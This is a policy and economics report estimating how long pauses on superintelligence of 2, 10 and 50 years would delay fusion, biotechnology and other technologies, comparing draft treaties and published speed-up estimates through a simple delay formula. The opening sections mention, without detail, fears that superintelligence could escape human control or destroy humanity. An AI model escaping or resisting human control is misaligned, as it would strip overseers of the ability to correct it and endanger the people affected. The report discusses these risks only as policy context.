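# What a pause on superintelligence would cost in delayed technology: fusion, nanotechnology, gene editing and other hard engineering problems

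## What would a pause stop, and what would it leave running?

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including research. Nobody has built one, though many AI companies say they aim to. Its supporters expect it to solve engineering problems that would take human researchers decades, such as cheap fusion power or the repair of ageing tissue. Others fear it and expect it to escape human control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%.

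Proposals for a pause call for a deliberate, enforced postponement of superintelligence, regardless of which lesser AI they still permit. The opportunity cost of a pause, meaning the benefit given up by choosing it over another course, is having new technology sooner. If a treatment would have reached patients in 2040 with a superintelligence's help but reaches them in 2050 without it, the pause has delayed it by ten years. Calculating such a delay requires first knowing what the pause forbids.

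The proposals differ most over expert-level AI, meaning AI that matches top human experts at nearly all cognitive work, and may be faster and cheaper, but is not superintelligent. Some would stop AI well short of that level, while others would allow it, with billions of copies at work. In fields such as fusion or gene editing, human researchers would carry on with roughly today's software under the first kind of proposal, while skilled research labour would become almost free under the second.

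### Treaties that stop short of expert-level AI

The Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public firmly backs the attempt. It sets no end date, and its conditions could take five years to meet or eighty. Someone also has to decide which computers, training runs and research projects the prohibition would cover, and two drafts propose a scope.

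The stricter proposal is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote to accompany their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. They define superintelligence as any AI superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can reliably predict what a new system will be able to do before training it, they instead use the amount of computation that goes into the training, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

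Under the proposed agreement, signatories would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to notify a new international agency in advance, supply the training code, and stop if the agency ordered it. Smaller runs would need no permission. A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on sixteen H100s, the Nvidia chips the drafters use as a reference. Sixteen of them cost around $500,000 in 2025. The 10²⁴ limit is about a third of the 3×10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in mid-2025. By then, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit.

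Those older models could keep running. Many are free to download, and nobody could recall them. But signatories would cap further training of them at 10²³ FLOP, so existing chatbots would stay more or less as they are, without successors.

The treaty has unlimited duration, and no article specifies when the ban would end. Yudkowsky and Soares left that out deliberately because they consider agreeing on how AI development should eventually continue a further difficult step. The parties would review the treaty every three years. A state could withdraw on twelve months' notice, but only by giving up its large chip clusters or making them inoperable. Other states could still use force against it if it then worked towards superintelligence. Any estimate of the delay under this treaty therefore has to allow for the possibility that humans must develop every technology on the list without a superintelligence,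 however long that takes.

Scher and colleagues wrote the second draft at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. It starts as an agreement between the United States and China, with the same FLOP thresholds, and other countries join later. Training runs in the middle band would need approval, and inspectors from both countries would be on site. They expect the halt to last "potentially decades", until developers can build superintelligence safely. They also want it to take effect before anyone builds AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains and could automate AI research. Their agreement would therefore rule out expert-level AI as well as superintelligence, and they acknowledge that it gives up beneficial capabilities.

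### A slowdown that runs on expert-level AI

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), usually called Plan A after its subtitle, describes a deal between the American and Chinese governments that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit research group whose best-known member is Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI.

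Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains how the plan works in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments trace nearly all AI chips and bring them into data centres that each side can audit. They then set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. Companies keep training and selling models below the ceiling, moving quickly from the early 2030s, until everyone stops in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of top human geniuses. These systems stay inside secured data centres and spend the following years working on alignment, which means making an AI's goals match what people want from it, and on most of humanity's other problems.

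To people living through it, the result would hardly feel like a pause. In the 80,000 Hours Podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), the scenario's economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments cap growth at one doubling a year by rationing computing power through tradable permits. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. Everyone lives on a citizens' dividend, which Alexander puts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for the collapse in prices. A reader's comment under the project's announcement quotes a garbled footnote that says world output grows by "200x orders of magnitude" over the 2030s. This must mean a factor of 200, or about 70% a year, which is under the cap.

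All of this comes from the project's own economic model. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, which gives the 2032 projection as 50%, notes that critics dispute the model's assumptions about the returns to automating research and how fast new technology spreads. If the critics are right, the world under a slowdown would be poorer than the model projects. But slow diffusion would also delay the benefits of a superintelligence's inventions, so less would be lost by waiting for superintelligence.

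Plan A's one restriction on science is that the governments confine AI-assisted growth to jointly monitored special economic zones, because somebody could turn the technology that cures cancer into a biological weapon. Alexander gives a 200-storey nano-assembly plant as an example of what belongs in such a zone. Work on the subjects covered in later sections would therefore continue under inspection. Alexander expects cancer cures by 2035.

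The year 2040 is less firm than the title suggests. The pause can continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved. Alexander would accept waiting until 2100 if trustworthy AIs advised it, partly because he thinks they would probably have cured ageing by then. He would not want the world to do nothing for fifty years first, because he expects the deal to collapse before that.

### A year or two, and the state of play

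Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, asks for much less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he seeks an extra year or two through outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination among the companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Scher and colleagues estimate that an incomplete agreement could gain a similar amount of time. By their estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone, and the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries.

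If a short pause delays superintelligence by two years and everything else continues as before, it can delay other technologies by at most two years. By the same reasoning, Plan A would delay them by at most ten years if it keeps to its date, and probably by much less, because expert-level AI would be doing research in the meantime. The MIRI and Yudkowsky–Soares drafts put no such limit on the delay.

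None of these proposals is in force. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that there was no political will for theirs. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, lays out a gradual route to that proposal, beginning with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Plan A's writers give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the United States should now regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. Axios' *First look* at the plan listed a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China among the obstacles.

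### Protein models, plasma controllers and supercomputers

Two tools make good test cases for how much ordinary science the stricter drafts would restrict. One is a small AI controller that adjusts the magnetic fields around the hot gas, or plasma, in an experimental fusion reactor. The other is a model that predicts the shape of a protein. Neither could plan the destruction of humanity, so neither is a superintelligence under anyone's definition, and a ban on general-purpose systems alone would affect neither.

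A limit on computation, by contrast, applies whatever the purpose of the training. Yudkowsky and Soares count any process that optimises an AI's parameters as a training run, and they concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude spellcheckers. A controller or protein model trained with less than 10²² FLOP needs no approval. Developers must report larger runs, and they need an exception for any above 10²⁴ FLOP.

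Both drafts allow exceptions. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, the agency's Executive Council can grant them by a two-thirds vote. The draft names medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but fusion would have to qualify under "other activities" that the agency's director judges safe. The MIRI draft is more permissive towards research. Its article on restricted research targets methods for training general-purpose systems and explicitly permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. The cap on training still applies, though a technical body may authorise large specialised runs, with narrow safety and medical purposes given as examples. A biologist with a large model could probably get a request considered under either draft, while a materials scientist would have less text to cite in support of one.

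Both drafts also require any cluster stronger than sixteen H100s to sit in a monitored facility, and Yudkowsky and Soares include "every supercomputer" among their examples. Inspectors could limit the speed of the links between chips, or the numerical precision of the calculations, to tell permitted work from forbidden training. If they could not verify a cluster's use, its owner would have to switch it off. Slower links would hamper fusion research, because a large plasma simulation spreads one calculation over many chips and depends on fast links between them. The agency may treat clusters more leniently where AI use is unlikely, so the effect on fusion would depend largely on how it used that discretion.

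Both drafts also restrict research into better AI chips, because efficient chips make it easier to train AI in secret. Scientists use these chips too. Yudkowsky and Soares considered shutting down production but decided against it, so laboratories could keep buying chips under the treaty. After a few years, though, they would still be buying the old chips when they would otherwise have bought better ones.

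One can reasonably argue that a pause would matter little to a field like fusion. Regulation has stifled single industries before without stopping the rest. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply over half of American electricity by 2000. Tightening rules helped to make new plants uneconomic, and the share settled at about a fifth, but the rest of American science and industry kept advancing. An AI ban would also directly affect few people. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the leading conferences draw some 70,000 attendees. Engineers who build magnets or breed tritium are in neither group. According to Kokotajlo, even if AI capabilities were frozen at their mid-2026 level, existing AI would still bring a transformation on the scale of the internet over twenty years.

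The nuclear comparison is imperfect, though, because a country that builds no reactors can burn gas, while a laboratory has no obvious substitute for computing. Alexander argues at Astral Codex Ten that chips and algorithms improve every year, so a system that needs a city-sized data centre today may need only university hardware later. Modest measures would slow that trend, but he thinks stopping it completely could take authoritarian-seeming interventions or a general slowdown of economic progress. He is arguing for a shorter pause, and he gives no worked estimate to support this judgement. Still, the drafts give some reason to take it seriously. Scher and colleagues expect models trained with any fixed amount of computation to keep getting more capable before an agreement takes effect, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect some progress that no research ban can effectively stop.

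Regulators who want to keep AI capability from rising would then have to lower the thresholds over time, which both drafts allow, at first by emergency order. Each reduction would bring smaller models under the rules, including protein models. In its first few years, a strict pause might barely slow fusion or gene editing, apart from depriving researchers of better AI. By the third decade, it could also slow the work human researchers do themselves, and the delay to that work could then grow longer than the pause itself.

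## How is the delay to a technology calculated?

A ten-year pause usually delays a technology by less than ten years. Engineers keep working during the pause, and some of their work, such as pouring concrete or waiting for cells to grow, would take just as long with a superintelligence in charge.

Few people have tried to estimate how long a superintelligence would need to build a particular technology. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, argues in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that futurists have thought hard about how good AI might become, but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It proposes defining one technology concretely, stating what the AI can do, and then estimating how long that AI would need to build it. It offers no formula for the delay a pause would cause. The formula derived here is simple arithmetic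 and comes from no published source, and the numbers in the worked example are invented.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that the gain from speeding up one part of a computing task is limited by that part's share of the total time. Suppose a part that takes 60% of the time becomes ten times faster. The other 40% takes as long as before, so the whole task takes 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.46 of its original time.

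The same reasoning works for a research project. Let c be the share of the project that is compressible work, meaning work that better or faster thinking can shorten. Let k be the speed-up factor, or how many times faster that work goes with superintelligence than with humans alone. The project then takes this fraction of the time humans would need:

f = 1 − c + c/k

Even if k were infinite, the project could go at most 1/(1 − c) times faster. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies this limit to whole fields. He guesses, for illustration, that thinking and routine labour make up 90% of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, which would allow work to go ten times faster, and 30% in commercial aviation, which would allow it to go about 1.4 times faster. Aviation's limit is lower because manufacturers must still test prototypes, satisfy regulators and build production lines,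 and airlines must replace their fleets.

Beyond a modest speed-up, c matters more than k. With c at 0.6, raising k from 10 to 100 only lowers f from 0.46 to about 0.41. Raising c from 0.6 to 0.8, with k at 10, lowers f to 0.28. So two people who disagree widely about how fast a superintelligence thinks may still roughly agree on f, provided they agree on how much of the work is thinking.

c is hard to estimate. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists delays in biology that today's AI barely shortens. Approval to use protected genomic data takes many months, peer review can take years, and training a scientist to work independently takes years. But people impose these delays, unlike the time a cell takes to divide, and institutions could choose to shorten some of them. A superintelligence might also find a design that needs less construction, or a test that produces results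 sooner. Duraisamy concedes that the bottlenecks depend on one another and that their proportions could shift once AI crosses some threshold.

Money can also change c. If a field needs results from ten test reactors that each take six years to build, building them all at once takes six years instead of the sixty needed to build them one after another. The fixed part of a project is therefore the time taken by the longest chain of slow steps that must be done in order, which can be much less than the total for all the slow steps.

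### From two finishing dates to a delay

Let H be the number of years from today until humans finish the technology without a superintelligence's help, which gives the human-pace date. Let S be the number of years from today until superintelligence arrives if there is no pause, and let P be the number of years the pause delays its arrival.

If H is less than S, humans finish before superintelligence would have arrived anyway, and the pause costs that technology nothing.

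Otherwise, without a pause, superintelligence arrives after S years, when H − S years of work remain at human pace. It needs only f times as long to finish, so the technology arrives after S + (H − S) × f years.

With a pause, humans may finish before superintelligence comes. The technology then arrives after H years, and subtracting the earlier date leaves a delay of (H − S) × (1 − f). If humans do not finish in time, superintelligence takes over after S + P years with H − S − P years of work left, and the same subtraction leaves P × (1 − f). One line covers both outcomes:

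delay = min(P, H − S) × (1 − f)

where min means the smaller of the two quantities.

Suppose that, counting from 2026, humans alone would finish a technology in 19 years (H = 19), in 2045, and that superintelligence would arrive in 4 years without a pause (S = 4), in 2030. With c = 0.6 and k = 10, f = 0.46. Without a pause, 15 years of human work would remain when superintelligence arrives, and it would complete that work in 6.9 years, near the end of 2036.

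- A 2-year pause moves the finish to about the start of 2038, a delay of 1.1 years.
- Under a 10-year pause, humans complete ten of the fifteen years of work by 2040. Superintelligence does the rest in 2.3 years, and the delay is 5.4 years.
- Under a 50-year pause, humans finish by themselves in 2045, when the pause still has 35 years to run. The delay is 8.1 years.

Lengthening the pause from 10 years to 50 adds only 2.7 years to the delay, because a longer pause cannot delay a technology further once humans have finished it. During a 10-year pause, humans complete six years of compressible work and four years of construction and waiting. A superintelligence would need the same four years for construction and waiting but only 0.6 years for the compressible work, so the pause delays the technology by 5.4 years.

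P can be longer than the ban itself. If a ban lasts ten years and chipmakers and AI companies then need five more to get back to where they were, P is fifteen years, and a technology could be delayed by more than the ten years of the ban.

### Faster or slower research during the pause

So far humans have worked at an unchanged pace, which is unlikely under most proposals. Let a be the number by which the pause's conditions multiply that pace. If the technology is still unfinished when the pause ends, researchers have done a × P years of work in the meantime, and the delay becomes:

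delay = P × (1 − a × f)

If permitted AI makes research and construction together go one and a half times as fast, a is 1.5. In the example, researchers complete fifteen years of work during a 10-year pause and finish just as it ends, in 2040. The delay falls from 5.4 years to 3.1, and extending the pause to 50 years would not increase it. If they finish before the pause ends, the delay is (H − S) × (1/a − f). If a is about 2.2, the delay disappears, because permitted AI would then be as useful to this project as a superintelligence. Amdahl's law makes this more plausible, because with 40% of the work fixed, no intelligence could make the project go more than 2.5 times as fast.

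A strict treaty could lower *a* below 1 by depriving scientists of better chips and larger models. If scientists work at four-fifths of their former pace, the 10-year pause delays the technology by 6.3 years.

### Research before construction, or after it

The formula also assumes an even mix of thinking and waiting throughout the project, which is seldom the case. Suppose the 15 years of work left in 2030 consist of 9 years of compressible research followed by 6 years of construction. Without a pause, superintelligence does the research in 0.9 years and construction takes 6, so the technology still arrives near the end of 2036. During a 10-year pause, humans do all nine years of research and one year of construction. When superintelligence arrives in 2040, five years of construction remain, which it cannot shorten. The delay is 8.1 years, the same as under the 50-year pause.

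A pause causes less delay when the waiting comes first. If patients in a medical study need six years of follow-up before nine years of analysis and redesign can begin, a 2-year pause causes no delay, because researchers would have spent those two years waiting anyway. A 10-year pause causes a delay of 3.6 years.

### Technologies that humans could never build

Human researchers may never be able to develop some technologies. Work on these would make no progress during a pause, so a is zero. The delay equals the full length of the pause, because a superintelligence would start from the same place P years later.

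Even a small chance that humans alone could never build a technology can add years to the average delay from a long pause. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the example technology follows the human schedule and a 10% chance that humans could never build it. The average delay under a 50-year pause rises from 8.1 years to 12.3, and 5 of those 12.3 years come from the 10% chance. Under a 2-year pause, the same 10% chance adds only about a month.

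The table gives the delay in years for each version of the example.

| Assumption | 2-year pause | 10-year pause | 50-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix of work, unchanged human pace | 1.1 | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| Permitted AI raises the pace to 1.5 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Restrictions lower the pace to 0.8 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 11.9 |
| All compressible research comes first | 1.8 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| All fixed-time work comes first | 0 | 3.6 | 8.1 |
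| Humans could never build it | 2 | 10 | 50 |

### Three pauses and an assumed arrival date

The rest of this report uses pauses of 2, 10 and 50 years as the standard cases for every technology. They correspond roughly to the extra year or two that Amodei wants, to Plan A, and to a treaty that stays in force for decades. In all three cases, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a pause, so the pauses delay it to 2032, 2040 and 2080.

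The year 2030 is an assumption, and forecasts vary widely around it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives an early forecast, with a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a later one for artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert expects this in 2050 if it comes before 2100, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065.

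Neither milestone is quite superintelligence, and the evidence for the early dates is thin. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project changed their forecasts mainly because of a November 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. METR found that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI itself. However, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important data. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, says that faster AI research is evidence only about AI research. Progress in other fields might still have to wait for data that nobody has collected.

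The forecasts are unsteady too. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracked named forecasters and found that most who changed their dates during 2025 moved them later, while everyone who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. The wording of a question can matter even more. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a December 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098.

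A short pause delays a technology by about the same amount whichever forecaster is right, as long as superintelligence would arrive well before the human-pace date. The 2-year pause delays the example technology by 1.1 years whether superintelligence would have arrived in 2028, 2030 or 2040. The delay from a longer pause depends more on the arrival date. The 50-year pause causes a delay of 9.2 years if superintelligence would have arrived in 2028, but 2.7 years if it would have arrived in 2040, because by then humans have only five years of work left. If superintelligence would not have arrived until 2050, humans finish first and none of the three pauses delays the technology.

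## How much faster could superintelligence research and build?

The worked example assumed that a superintelligence would finish a project about twice as fast as humans. Estimates for real research range from less than one and a half times as fast to more than two hundred. These estimates are for research as a whole, so they correspond to 1/f in the formula, not to k, which covers only the compressible work. Much of the disagreement is over how many research tasks AI can take over and how much the remaining tasks would slow down the rest.

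### A century of biology in ten years

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after someone builds what he calls powerful AI. He uses the term for a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times faster than a person. The system can also direct laboratory work, through robots or by telling people what to do. He considers this essential because it would let a virtual biologist design better experiments and invent better instruments, rather than be limited to analysing the data it is given.

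He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries together arguably drive more than half of progress in the field. Most are tools or techniques, such as genome sequencing, new kinds of microscope, CRISPR gene editing, or optogenetics, which uses light to make nerve cells fire. A new tool helps everyone who uses it, so inventing tools faster would speed up much other work.

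Amodei thinks many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at at least ten times the present rate. A tiny number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than long, undirected searching. Many of the discoveries also came later than they could have. He points out that biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. The projects behind the discoveries were often small and short of money. Since most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, a large workforce could pursue many at once.

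This is decent evidence that more thinking would help, but it relies on hindsight. When a discovery looks overdue, a missing idea is easier to notice than a missing reagent or dataset. Amodei's tenfold figure also depends on his belief that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries. If those discoveries account for half of progress and start coming ten times as often, while the other half continues at its old pace, biology as a whole moves only 5.5 times as fast.

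He also lists five limits on what intelligence can do. One is the speed of the outside world, because cells and animals take time to grow and many experiments cannot begin until an earlier one has finished. Another is a shortage of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and he doubts that a superintelligence would do drastically better with the same results. A third is intrinsic complexity, since nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead. People impose a fourth limit through laws, habits and slow institutions, which he thinks have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. The last is physical law, such as the speed of light or the minimum energy a computation needs.

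He expects an AI to find ways around all of these limits except physical law, given time. It might replace an animal experiment with a test on cells, design a bigger accelerator, or help to simplify the rules for clinical trials. The limits would therefore matter most in the first years.

They are also why he predicts a tenfold gain rather than a hundredfold one. He is very sceptical that a hundred years of progress could happen in one year, because too many animal experiments and expensive laboratories would have to work the first time. But he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, because laboratories could run huge numbers of experiments in parallel, even though some waiting would be unavoidable.

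Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. If a very effective drug takes about a year from start to finish, and researchers need only a few attempts, trials would fit within the decade he forecasts. His argument is more convincing for infections than for ageing, where he accepts that researchers would need a quicker way to measure results.

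Amodei calls the tenfold figure a guess, and he has no calculation behind it. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) note in *AI in Science* that chief executives of AI companies may be too optimistic and that bold forecasts help them raise money.

### A calculation from research effort

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calculates a similar figure for technology in general by estimating how much research effort AI will add.

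Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The paper measures AI research effort as the number of human researchers who could do the same work remotely, and estimates that it grows at least 25-fold a year. This estimate multiplies a roughly 2.5-fold annual rise in the computing power available for running AI models by a roughly tenfold annual fall in the cost of running a model of a given ability. While AI contributes only a little, total research effort barely changes. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, the total starts to grow nearly as fast as AI research effort.

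Doubling research effort, however, less than doubles progress, because researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each later one takes more work, and people working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, the paper calculates that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years, nearly doubling every year, to produce as much progress in that decade as a century would at today's pace.

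A simplified calculation that ignores duplication gives a similar result. At 4% growth, humans would put in about 1,260 times this year's research effort over the next hundred years. If progress depends on total effort, AI could produce the same progress in a decade by putting in that much effort. Effort that grows 600-fold over ten years adds up to about 940 times this year's effort, enough for 93 years of progress. If effort grew a thousandfold, the total would be enough for 103 years.

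In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for ten years after AI matches human researchers. Power shortages have stopped training runs from getting bigger, and gains come only from better algorithms and more chips. The total increase is about ten-million-fold, although a later passage in the paper gives ten billion. The paper estimates that this would produce over three hundred years of progress in the decade, and a simplified calculation gives about 315.

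Because discoveries keep getting harder, each extra century of progress takes about 50 times as much effort as the one before. This makes the estimate less sensitive to errors in the AI forecast. Even if effort grew only ten thousandfold, a thousandth of the conservative figure, the simplified calculation would still give about 150 years of progress.

The estimate is much more sensitive to the assumption that AI thinking can replace every other input to research. Laboratories also need equipment, pilot plants and time for experiments to run. The paper allows for this by raising the required growth in effort to ten thousandfold, but it offers no measurement to support that figure. No amount of extra thinking can replace an experiment that researchers still need to run.

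It does give reasons to expect the obstacles to be manageable. With so much thinking available, researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing the most informative experiments. They could also get more from old data and replace some laboratory work with simulations. Overall progress is also an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could supply a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics made no progress.

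That last point makes the figure hard to apply to any particular technology. Fusion research could continue at its old pace even in a decade that brought a century of progress on average.

### When slow tasks hold up the rest

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives slow tasks much more weight. He treats research as a large set of tasks, each done by people or machines, and makes the rate of progress a kind of average of what they get done:

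rate of progress = constant × [average of r^θ over all tasks]^(1/θ)

Here r is the output at one task, and θ (theta) sets how far a slow task holds back the others. The constant includes the effect of discoveries already made. With θ at 1, the formula is an ordinary average, so excellent work on one task makes up for poor work on another. Jones assumes θ is below zero. At −1, the formula is a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the lowest values. If two tasks each have an output of 1 and one rises to a million, the ordinary average rises to about 500,000, while the harmonic mean stays just under 2.

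Jones then asks how much faster research would go on a fixed budget if AI became infinitely good at the tasks it performs. With θ at −1, his answers follow a simple rule:

speed-up = 1/u²

where u is the share of today's research budget that goes on tasks AI does not improve.

Official statistics put labour at around two-thirds of research spending, with equipment, buildings and materials making up the rest. If AI perfected all the research tasks that machines and materials now do, u, the share of tasks not perfected, would be 2/3, and research would go 2.25 times as fast. But the equipment includes microscopes and particle accelerators, which are not AI. If AI perfected only half of the non-labour tasks, u would be 5/6 and research would go 1.44 times as fast. If it perfected all the non-labour tasks and also took over a quarter of human research tasks, research would go 4 times as fast,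 or 225 times as fast if it took over nine-tenths of them.

The rule has a square in it because the saving counts twice, once in time and once in money. If a third of the work takes no time, the whole goes 1.5 times as fast, as Amdahl's law predicts. That third also stops costing anything, so the laboratory can spend the money on the remaining tasks, which then go another 1.5 times as fast. The second gain requires tasks that money can speed up. A laboratory can hire more technicians, but spending more does not make a cell culture grow faster. If money could not speed up any of the remaining tasks, the speed-up would be 1/u, or 15 instead of 225.

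For research to go ten times as fast with θ at −1, AI would have to take over at least half of all human research tasks, roughly, however productive it was. The more tasks it took over beyond that, the less productive it would need to be. At 60% of human tasks, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now, and at 80% only about 10 times.

The value of −1 comes partly from an earlier study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The estimates were below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. The study compared the people in research teams, so applying its result to machines is an extrapolation. Jones also notes that a computer does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. If bottlenecks were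 weaker, with θ at −1/2, the rule would use a cube instead of a square, and the 2.25 would become about 3.4.

Superintelligence, as defined here, would take over nearly all the intellectual tasks, but that alone would not produce the largest multiple, because people do much research work by hand and research also depends on equipment. Suppose robots handle the manual work too, so that AI does everything people now do in research, while instruments, buildings and materials stay as they are. Then u is 1/3 and research goes 9 times as fast, close to Amodei's figure. For research to go much faster than that, the AI would have to improve the equipment as well. These multiples are immediate gains, and Jones expects them to shrink over time in fields where progress makes the remaining problems harder.

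The table applies the estimates to the earlier example, in which humans have 15 years of work left in 2030. It gives the delay in years, assuming humans keep working at their usual pace during the pause.

| Estimate | Speed-up | 2-year pause | 10-year pause | 50-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones: AI perfects half of non-labour tasks | 1.44 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Jones: AI perfects all non-labour tasks | 2.25 | 1.1 | 5.6 | 8.3 |
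| Jones: all of those and a quarter of human tasks | 4 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 11.3 |
| Amodei: biology and medicine | 10 | 1.8 | 9.0 | 13.5 |
| Jones: all of those and nine-tenths of human tasks | 225 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 14.9 |

Raising the speed-up from 10 times to 225 times adds only a year to the delay from a 10-year pause, while raising it from 1.44 times to 4 times adds more than four years. The delay therefore depends much more on whether slow experiments would hold a superintelligence to less than twice the human pace than on whether it would do research ten or a thousand times faster than humans.

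Other economists expect much smaller effects. Agrawal and colleagues quote Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise economic output by at most 0.9% in total over ten years. His estimate excludes changes to how science is done, because he thinks a large change is unlikely in that time. They also report a model by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI eventually speeds up growth, but output is only 4% higher after 20 years, and 19% higher after 40, than it would have been at a constant growth rate. Both estimates are of economic output, which can lag far behind what researchers know how to make.

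Agrawal and colleagues assume that science will still need human judgement for perhaps the next ten years. A superintelligence would by definition have that judgement, so their work is a better guide to the AI that a pause might still allow than to superintelligence.

The optimists' figures do not depend entirely on superintelligence. Amodei's powerful AI is somewhat better than the best human experts, and much of its advantage comes from speed and numbers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* bases its basic estimate on AI that matches human researchers and then grows in number. A pause that allowed expert-level AI might therefore keep most of the gain. Suppose that from 2030 expert-level AI made research and construction together 8 times as fast, and superintelligence would have made them 10 times as fast. The 15 years of work would then take 1.9 years instead of 1.5, so even a 50-year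 pause would delay the technology by less than five months.

### Robots that build robots

The discussion so far has assumed that intelligence cannot speed up construction. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Forethought calls a rough research note, considers how quickly physical production could grow once AI can do all the thinking. Forethought expects three stages. In the first, people do manual work under AI direction. In the second, robots run the factories and build more robots. In the third, production shifts to nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines that can build a very wide range of structures.

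AI could start directing people before anyone has good robots. Workers would wear phones with cameras and microphones, and the AI would advise each of them in real time while improving the organisation of whole factories. Forethought estimates that this would raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three rough figures. Workers would become twice as productive, since studies find that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better organisation would make firms three times as productive, which is roughly the gap between top firms and the average one. The number of manual workers would also double, as people who lost office jobs to AI moved into manual work. The product is twelve, which Forethought rounds to ten.

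The multiplication probably counts some of the gain twice, since top firms are ahead partly because they employ better workers. They may also own better machines, which advice through an earpiece cannot supply. A factory with twice as many workers also needs more tools and materials to double its output. The true gain could easily be three or four times. Whatever its size, it would come only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

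For growth to continue, robots have to build more robots. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Forethought estimates that with today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it, the number could double in about a year.

The main method behind this estimate, which the note says Damon Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt suggested, is to calculate how quickly industry could double its own capital. In 2022 American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note gives these figures in billions, almost certainly by mistake.) If everything they made had been new factories and machines, they would have doubled their capital in about two years. This leaves out the cost of human labour, but Forethought thinks that running the factories day and night would more than compensate. Better management by AI could also make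 production two to four times faster, cutting the doubling time to roughly a year or less.

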